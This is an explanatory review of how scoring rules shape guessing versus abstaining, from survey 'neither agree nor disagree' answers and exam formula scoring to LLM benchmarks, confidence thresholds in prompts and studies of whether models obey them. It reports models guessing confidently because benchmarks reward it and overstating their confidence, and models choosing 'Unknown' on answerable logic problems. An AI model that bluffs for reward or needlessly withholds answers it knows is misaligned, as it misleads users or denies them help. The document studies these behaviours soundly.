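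### "Neither agree nor disagree"

Many surveys have a middle reply, such as "neither agree nor disagree", but it is ambiguous. It is true of people who have no opinion because they have never thought about the subject, as well as people who have weighed the arguments and come out exactly in the middle.

*Middle alternatives revisited*, by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, reports a survey of 3,113 people in Britain in spring 2008. Interviewers asked each person one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. The reply card did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded it if someone said it. They then asked anyone who chose the middle reply whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no opinion.

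Between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the people who chose the middle reply had no opinion. On the European Commission, 30% had chosen the middle and another 29% had volunteered "don't know". After the follow-up, more than half of the whole sample had no view. An analyst who coded the middle reply as moderate opinion would have greatly overestimated how many people held moderate views. The error also affected comparisons between groups. Men and people interested in politics appeared more favourable to the Commission than others, but both differences lost statistical significance once the researchers moved the people without opinions out of the middle.

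Krosnick could object that some people may have said in the follow-up that they had no opinion because it saved them from explaining one. But satisficing should be most common among people who don't care about the subject. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith found that people who first chose the middle answer and then admitted they had no opinion were more interested in politics or science than those who said "don't know" straight away, though on nanotechnology the difference fell just short of significance. They seem to have felt that they ought to have a view and chosen the middle answer to avoid admitting they had none.

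Putting "don't know" on the card did not solve this. In a second survey that autumn, the printed option raised "don't know" answers about the Commission by seven points, but all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The number choosing the middle answer stayed the same, as it did on a question about genetically modified food. Offering a way to abstain helps only if people are willing to use it, and these people were still unwilling to admit that they didn't know. The three subjects were deliberately obscure, however, and far fewer people would have had to hide that they didn't know on more familiar ones.

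### How much the respondent knows

Both camps expect people who know little to choose "don't know" most often, and surveys show that they do. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, poorly informed people chose it 22.5% of the time, and well-informed people 10.7%. The camps disagree about what people who choose "don't know" would have said if it hadn't been offered, and the answer seems to differ between poorly informed and well-informed people.

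Elkjær and Wlezien estimated how many would have answered at random without the option, based on how far opinion moved towards an even split in its absence. The estimate was 37% overall, 73% for the poorly informed and only 4% for the well informed.

By these figures, a "don't know" option removes about 11 of every 100 answers from well-informed people, of which ten reflect real preferences and fewer than one is a guess. Among poorly informed people, it removes 22 or 23 of every 100, of which about 16 are guesses and six reflect real preferences. The method assumes that everyone who did not answer at random had a genuine preference, and that these preferences divided in the same way as those of people who took a side when the option was available. An answer prompted by an attractive name would violate that assumption, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But the difference between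 the groups is large enough that it would remain even if the numbers were considerably off. It fits Elkjær and Wlezien's advice to leave the option out on prominent issues, where it mostly removes real answers, and to consider including it on obscure ones.

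## When does a scoring rule make guessing the best policy?

The usual scoring rule for language model tests gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average. A guess can never score worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it guessed this way for 1,000 people, it would get about three right and 997 wrong, and it would rank above a model that declined every question.

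### The break-even probability

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. An answer then earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining still earns 0, so answering is better when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. It rises with the penalty:

| Penalty for an error, L | Threshold, t | Average score for an answer with p = 0.6 |
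|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty is 0 or 1 and decline if it is 3 or 9.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the same rule for pattern recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and r for a rejection, the system should classify only when its best label has a probability above 1 − r. On a test, abstaining loses 1 point compared with a correct answer, and an error loses 1 + L. Dividing the first loss by the second gives r = 1/(1 + L), so 1 − r is L/(1 + L), the threshold above.

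Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, with r = 0.2 a yes-or-no classifier only has to determine whether the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. The rule treats 0.88 and 0.96 the same way. A penalty for errors can therefore teach a model when to answer without teaching it how sure to sound. With only two categories, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so declining is never the better choice when the penalty is 1 or less.

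Some scores have a threshold that nobody has stated. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA and summarized each model's results with an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the answered ones:

F = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × wrong + declined)

They point out a flaw in the F-score: it rewards guessing whenever a guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. The real threshold is lower. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing therefore raises the F-score, on average, whenever 2p is greater than the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its score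 on average.

In the same test, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-4o scores higher on accuracy and, narrowly, on F-score. A penalty of 1 point per error would reverse the order, with GPT-4o at −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude at −7.2. Wei and colleagues also suggest a score with a penalty for errors, and note that with a penalty of 9 points, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero.

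### Exams that deduct marks

Examiners worked on this problem long before language models existed. Their traditional solution, formula scoring, deducts 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer to a question with k options. One cell biology exam, described in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, deducted 1 point for a wrong answer on two-option questions, and 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 points on questions with three, four and five options.

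Putting L = 1/(k − 1) into the formula gives a threshold of 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the example of a student who knows nothing and guesses on 40 four-option questions. The student can expect 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0, the same as for a blank paper.

The deduction makes blind guessing pointless but doesn't discourage informed guessing. A student who can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing right. On 15 such questions, that student can expect to get five right and ten wrong, for a net gain of 1⅔ points. Exams once came with instructions not to guess when unsure. Frary reports that in 1967 the psychologist Frederick Davis objected to these instructions because students who ignored them would tend to outscore equally able students who followed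 them.

*To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) concludes more generally that, under formula scoring, a student who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank. It recommends just counting correct answers, partly because the results then depend less on how students feel about risk. This is reasonable advice for an exam meant to rank students, since everyone answers every question and has the same chance to be lucky, but it is worse for testing a language model. People will later rely on the model's answers, and a habit of guessing can mislead them.

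### What students do

Students respond differently to penalties for wrong answers. In an experiment with practice questions from an American history test, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* found that everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although both groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the difference. Students who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

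But penalties don't always put women at a disadvantage. Perrone and Funk (*Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, 2016) studied more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university, randomly varying which part of a final exam carried penalties. Women did better than men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how many questions students answered but not their overall scores.

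Researchers have also asked whether students would do better than chance on the questions they leave blank. According to Frary, a 1977 experiment found that they would, and that the marks they lost were related to personality. A large 1984 study found no evidence of this, but a 1986 reanalysis found above-chance results in one part of it. In *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999), medical students went back and answered true-or-false questions they had marked "don't know", and beat chance by only about 5%. Most of these "don't know" answers seem to have been accurate, much like those in the British survey experiment, where people's best guesses were no better than chance.

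Two scoring rules with the same threshold can still affect students differently. Instead of deducting a third of a point for errors on four-option questions, an examiner could give a quarter of a point for blanks. The second scale is the first one shifted and stretched, so the threshold is still 25%. But *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two schemes give students the same incentives only if the students are indifferent to risk.

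Test-takers don't always guess at random when wrong answers carry no penalty. Andra and Magnano analysed mathematics questions from University of Turin entrance tests that counted only correct answers, and found no evidence of systematic guessing.

The usual reinforcement learning methods raise a model's average reward, so they give it no particular reason to avoid risk. But a model can misjudge its chance of being right, and then even a well-chosen penalty will lead it to choose the wrong questions to answer.

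### When a hedge pays

A hedge needs a separate calculation because it still gives an answer. Suppose a plain correct answer earns 1 point, a correct hedged answer loses h of that point, a confident error costs c, and a hedged error costs nothing. The average scores are:

- plain answer: p − (1 − p)c
- hedged answer: p(1 − h)

The hedged answer scores higher when p < c / (c + h). If confident errors cost nothing, so that c = 0, the right-hand side is zero and hedging never pays, however unsure the model is. With c = 0.3 and h = 0.2, hedging pays below 0.6:

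| Reply | If correct | If wrong | Average at p = 0.5 | Average at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this rule, a plain answer means only that the model's confidence was at least 60%. A reader who takes the answer as nearly certain will trust it too much, even though the model has answered in the way that maximizes its expected score. For a plain answer to mean at least 90% confidence, c must be nine times h.

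In this example, a model would always do better to offer a hedged guess, such as "perhaps September 10", than to say "I don't know", because a hedged guess with any chance of being right has a positive average score. If correct hedged answers received full credit, the model would do best to hedge everything it wasn't certain of, and readers would learn very little from its hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* tries to prevent this with its quota. Penalizing hedged errors, though less than plain ones, would make abstaining the better policy when the model's chance of being right is low.

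These calculations also help interpret graders that differ from the example. SimpleQA's grader marks a hedged answer correct if the answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong, so hedging doesn't change the score. Reward models like those Fein and colleagues tested tend to penalize a hedge whether or not the answer is right. When they do, the best policy is to leave the hedge out at every level of confidence.

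### Scoring the stated probability

Right-or-wrong marking gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately or to exaggerate it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states a probability beside its answer. The score depends only on the answer, so the model earns the same average score whether it states 60%, 95% or 100%.

Models may exaggerate their confidence even when the scoring rule doesn't reward it. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence in it, and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence. These percentages didn't count towards the SimpleQA score, so an incentive to score well on SimpleQA can't explain why they were too high. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and checked how often the most common answer came up. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched its accuracy,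 so the variation in its answers carried information about its chance of being right that its stated percentages only partly reflected.

To control stated confidence, a test has to score it. One established method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the average is

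p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is smallest when q equals p. Reporting the true probability is therefore the best policy, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. With p = 0.6, the average score is 0.24 for a model that reports 60%, 0.36 for one that reports 95%, and 0.40 for one that reports 100%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference between q and the outcome, the model with p = 0.6 would average 0.48 by reporting 60% and 0.40 by reporting 100%, so it would do better by claiming to be certain than by reporting its actual confidence.

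The Brier score also distinguishes between cases with the same calibration error. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model knows 60 answers and guesses 40. If it reports 100% on the questions it knows and 50% on its guesses, its Brier score is 0.10. If it reports 80% for everything, its score is 0.16. Its calibration error is zero in both cases. Reporting 95% for everything gives a Brier score of about 0.18.

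With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Giving a point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier score prevents this. The model then does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its true probability p of being correct, which earns p² on average. But p² is never negative, so if abstaining earns 0, the model still has no reason to abstain. The reported confidence shows which answers are guesses, but the score doesn't make guessing rarer. Whether such a score works as a training reward is a separate question.

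### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues use these incentives to explain why models keep making things up after post-training. They also argue that pretraining will produce some errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

The argument compares writing with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

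error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − two corrections

One correction is the number of valid replies divided by the number of wrong ones, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The other measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training text produce the statements that the model rates above the cutoff.

Suppose a model knows nothing about birthdays and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date in the test. Half of those dates are true, so it misjudges half the test. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, and subtracting 1/364, the ratio of valid dates to wrong ones, leaves about 99.7%, since the miscalibration term is zero. The model's guesses would be wrong almost exactly that often.

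Pretraining tends to keep the miscalibration term small. If a model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cutoff, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would normally correct them. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly, so its miscalibration term would be large. The theorem therefore doesn't show that errors are unavoidable in a finished chatbot, and OpenAI says in its summary that they are not.

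For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts missing from its training text. Developers can estimate that share from the fraction of facts that appear there exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't define errors by an independent standard of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could appear in the source text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by producing a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version separates valid replies from wrong ones, but its main result assumes training text without errors, while real text contains many, which models can also copy.

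The theorem concerns whether statements are wrong, not how confidently they are worded. The model in the birthday example gives each date a probability of 1/365, so its internal probabilities are accurate. But it writes a single date, probably without a hedge, because most of the text it learned from states birthdays that way. A reader then sees a confident error, even though the model gave that date a very low probability.

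### Why guessing survives

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses.

Most of the ten benchmarks in the review come from two well-known public leaderboards. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam were added for their influence. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix faults in software and gets credit only if its fix passes a set of tests, so a broken fix and an admission of failure both score zero. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, also reports calibration error, but its main measure is accuracy.

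WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives any credit for "I don't know". It uses another model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing a falsehood. The reviewers inferred this from the rubric and did not measure it. Because the ten benchmarks were chosen for their prominence, they are better evidence of what developers advertise than of everything they test in private.

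The SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini shows how much a ranking can depend on the penalty. OpenAI's summary gives slightly different figures from those in the 2026 article:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

A penalty of 0.05 points per error would be enough to put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question. A model that could recognize its better answers would score above zero by giving only those. Because a model can outscore both without answering anything, a penalty score should be reported with coverage, the share of questions answered.

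The comparison is weaker as evidence about causes, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. The table doesn't show what made o4-mini answer almost everything.

### Putting the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the threshold to the instructions of existing benchmarks. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, with an explanation that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses 3. More generally, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is the earlier formula solved for the penalty.

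Penalties for errors are not new, so the proposal rests on two other features. The first is a public confidence threshold, t. If a test doesn't state how much it penalizes errors, caution may be the best policy under one possible penalty and boldness under another, and a model can't determine which applies. With a stated threshold, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right is above t and otherwise decline. Developers also wouldn't have to agree on a single correct value for t.

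Kalai and colleagues would also apply the change to the main benchmarks. In OpenAI's summary, they argue that adding a few specialized tests will have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing.

They call the desired behaviour "behavioral calibration". A tester could check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds. A model that answers a question at 50% and 75% but declines it at 90% is acting as though its confidence lies between 75% and 90%, so the test can recover a rough probability without asking the model to state one. But models may not follow a threshold stated in the prompt, and following one requires some idea of p. That may be easier for a model that knows nothing about a subject than for one that knows a little. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has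 to work out how confident to be.

### Do leaderboards shape training?

Leaderboards don't train models, so a leaderboard that rewards guessing doesn't necessarily produce models that guess. OpenAI's summary acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed effect is indirect, with leaderboards influencing what developers choose to build and release.

In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala made the stronger claim that post-training itself penalizes "I don't know" as much as errors. His reason was that current evaluations do so, which doesn't show that post-training does. The claim is true of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but it doesn't necessarily apply to training on human preferences. People could prefer an honest "I don't know" to a wrong answer, or a reward model could favour firm wording for reasons unrelated to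 any leaderboard. Finding out requires testing the reward models themselves.

OpenAI's figures suggest that developers can resist pressure from benchmarks that reward guessing. The company released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though the model declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions and was slightly less accurate than o4-mini. Such benchmarks plausibly influence developers, but the evidence from Kalai and colleagues doesn't show how much.

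### Would users accept more abstentions?

Another objection is that people may want an answer even when it could be wrong. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to discourage models from abstaining, and changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove that reason.

We can add this to the formula. Suppose "I don't know" costs the user a points in wasted time or annoyance. An answer is then better on average when

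p > (L − a) / (1 + L)

With L = 3 and a = 0, the threshold is 75%. If a = 0.5, it falls to 62.5%. If a = 3, so that the user finds an abstention as bad as an error, it falls to zero, and the model should always guess. Right-or-wrong marking is therefore correct for some users. For example, someone trying to remember a film's title can check a suggestion in seconds and loses little if it is wrong. But a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine could be far worse for the user than being told to ask a pharmacist.

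High abstention rates on benchmarks probably overstate how often a careful model would decline in ordinary use, because benchmark questions can be harder than the ones people usually ask. Wei and colleagues made SimpleQA hard on purpose, keeping a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.

Users' reactions are also an unreliable guide to the right value of L. People notice immediately when a model declines, but they may not find out that an answer was wrong until much later, if at all. Someone who rates the answer "September 10" without knowing the real birthday can't take the error into account.

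## Does the wording of a prompt change whether a model answers or abstains?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, which will work only if models act on it. Researchers can test this by changing only the instructions for the same model and questions. In most of these tests, a few words about how to reply changed the number of abstentions far more than the size of the threshold or penalty did.

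### One added line

Moon ran the most detailed test, using twelve model versions and 1,000 questions. The versions came from four open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), each saved at three successive stages of post-training. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which Moon sampled evenly across subjects from famous to obscure.

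The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold t, and promised t points for abstaining. At t = 0.75, abstaining earned 0.75 points, a correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer nothing. This is the earlier penalty rule on a different scale, so the break-even probability is still 75%. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These were the average abstention rates:

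| | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. For the final version of Tülu 3, the rate rose from 4% to 76%. When the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

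Other wordings also changed the abstention rate. At t = 0.75, it was 35% with a paraphrase of the rule that specified the reply "I don't know" below the threshold, and 10% with one that just said to abstain. Asking for a reply of a few words brought the rate down to 9%. When Moon dropped the threshold altogether and told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they did so 55% of the time. The added line therefore probably worked more by giving the models something to say than by demanding a short reply, though Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects.

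The small models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so their rate could not rise much. But four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with the same line in the prompt, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

### Do models apply the threshold at all?

A model can follow the threshold and still abstain at the same rate at every setting. If it assigns each of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should decline every question at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon therefore looked at decisions on individual questions. A model that follows the rule and declines a question at 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, because it must have put its chance of being right below 50%.

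Without the added line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, and one version did so on 40%. Moon can't rule out that the stated threshold changed how confident the models were. But that would explain the inconsistencies only if a stricter threshold made the models more confident, which would be odd. With the added line, the inconsistencies fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, but a model that declines nearly every question has few chances to be inconsistent.

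Perhaps the models had no estimate of how likely they were to be right, and so had nothing to compare with the threshold. Moon tested this by supplying the probability. For 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its earlier answer, stated that this answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, repeated the threshold rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%.

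Moon measured how much less likely the model was to give its answer when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. The score is this drop for stated chances between 60 and 85%, where the decision should reverse, minus the drop for chances of 20, 40 and 95%, where the decision should stay the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average score was 0.037.

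This score harshly penalizes a model for shifting gradually from answering to abstaining. One such model would score only 0.22 even with its thresholds in the right place, but 0.037 is still far below that. A more serious complication is that Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability.

When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the numbers and the rule, the Tülu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. They could partly apply the rule in the abstract, but could hardly apply it to their own answers. Two of the bigger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present. But when these two models had to decide whether to answer real questions without being given a probability, the higher threshold raised their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

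### Larger models

Moon tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, mainly using one wording of the rule. According to Moon, four larger, leading commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by declining every question.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a more detailed test on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four answer options. The prompt told models to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, and to choose a fifth option if the estimate was below a stated threshold. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B all abstained more at higher thresholds, but they didn't switch from answering to abstaining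 at the stated threshold.

The researchers estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, using a separate set of questions to correct for overconfidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%. Gemma switched at about 54% and DeepSeek at about 76%, though DeepSeek switched only gradually. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. It should never have abstained at that threshold, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

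Gemma responded to the threshold only after the prompt was reworded. Under the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. For the main test they used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do under a favourable prompt, and a developer who tried only the first wording would have concluded that Gemma ignores thresholds.

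Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that changing the penalty for an error had almost no effect on how often ten models abstained, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered nearly everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Instructing them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

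The wording may be part of the reason. The prompt allowed "ABSTAIN" as a reply but then told the model to give its best answer and state its confidence, which a model could easily take as an instruction to answer. An earlier part of the *Causal Evidence* study, where models could abstain without a numerical threshold, used a prompt that encouraged abstention. It warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry". DeepSeek abstained on 82% of questions under that prompt. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek and different questions, so the comparison is loose, but Moon's results make it plausible that much of the gap comes from the prompt.

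### Abstaining on the right questions

A model can reduce its errors by abstaining at random, because some of the answers it withholds will be wrong. To judge whether it abstains on the right questions, researchers need to know what it would have said. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) required a model to give its best guess after each abstention. They could then calculate what share of its wrong answers it had withheld, and what share of its correct ones. The first share minus the second is 1 for a model that withholds all its wrong answers and none of its correct ones, and about 0 for one that abstains at random.

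One experiment compared two prompts on PopQA. The first told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The second asked for a confidence figure with each answer and gave a scoring rule of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. It also listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Under that scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model is more than 70% confident.

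| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 29% | 88% | 53% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | Full prompt | 56% | 64% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 70% | 47% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Full prompt | 71% | 50% | 12% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
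| Llama 3 8B | Full prompt | 45% | 69% | 20% | 0.49 |

With the simpler prompt, Llama withheld every wrong answer, but only because it answered almost no questions. GPT-5 mini withheld more of its wrong answers with the simpler prompt than with the full one, but it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

Each part of the full prompt helped GPT-5 mini choose which questions to answer. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of questions, and the difference fell to 0.33. Without the principles, it answered 68%, and the difference was 0.38. Removing the request for a confidence figure had the largest effect. The model then answered only 25% of questions, and the difference fell to 0.30. Including that request more than doubled the share of questions it answered, even though the payoffs were the same.

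Whether the prompt stated payoffs mattered more than how large they were. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 raises the confidence a model should have before answering from 70% to over 99%, but GPT-5 mini withheld almost the same share of its wrong answers as before. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points increased that share by about 30 percentage points. At that reward, a model should never answer, because a correct answer earns only 1 point, but GPT-5 mini still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

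In Moon's prompts, t is itself the reward for abstaining, and raising it made no difference. Moon suggests that the two findings are consistent if models respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns.

The 82% of questions on which DeepSeek abstained also included many it could answer correctly. It got 67.7% of all questions right without the option to abstain, compared with 13.8% when it could decline. On net, about two-thirds of the additional answers were correct.

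Confidence affects whether Gemma abstains, but it is only a modest guide to which questions Gemma should decline. *Causal Evidence* measured the difference between Gemma's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's internal state while the model worked on 500 other questions. Pushing towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and pushing towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Between those two settings, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, and about half of the additional answers were right.

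### Moving the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold t, a separate program can. Moon made each model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". A program used questions with known answers to convert that probability into an expected accuracy, and released the answer only if the expected accuracy was above t.

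This method answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. When the models decided for themselves under the added line, they answered 7 to 9% at every threshold. At t = 0.5 the program scored clearly higher than the models did, by about 0.07 points per question. At 0.75 the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 it was barely above zero. Moon found no clear sign that the program picked better questions than the models when both answered the same number. Its advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

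The method also needs suitable questions for fitting the conversion. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the program answered 29% of questions and scored below a policy of always abstaining. A given probability of "true" evidently meant lower accuracy on PopQA than on TriviaQA. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program abstained too often, but this did less harm, and at t = 0.5 it still beat the added line. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask could have either problem.

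### An "Unknown" option on questions that have answers

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, studied unnecessary abstention. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of premises and a conclusion to mark as true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option. On average, the results were:

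| Options | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false | 79.4% | about 21% | not offered |
| True, false, unknown | 59.5% | about 6% | 34.5% |

The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on the harder of the two problem sets, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% and the model chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time.

The option removed more than two-thirds of the errors, and accuracy among the problems the models answered rose from 79% to about 91%. Overall accuracy fell by 19.8 points, which Ling and colleagues treat as a failure, and it is one under right-or-wrong marking. With a 1-point penalty per error, the option lowers the score slightly, from about 59 to 54 per hundred problems. With a 3-point penalty, it more than doubles the score, from about 18 to 42.

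The researchers also reran the problems on which models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got 66% right, where chance would give 50%. The researchers calculate that models would get this score if they knew the answer to about 32% of these problems and guessed on the rest. So in roughly a third of the abstentions the model knew the answer, and the others look like real uncertainty.

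Models chose a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", nearly as often as "Unknown" when it replaced "Unknown" as an option. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option's position also made little difference. In 66% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", it did so again in all three repeat runs.

On four-option exam questions, by contrast, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Relabelling the true-or-false choices as A, B and C didn't remove the effect, so the letters don't explain the difference. The type of problem may explain it. A conclusion can fail to follow from its premises without being false, and both sets of logic problems include some for which "unknown" is the correct label, whereas an exam question implies that one of the listed answers is right.

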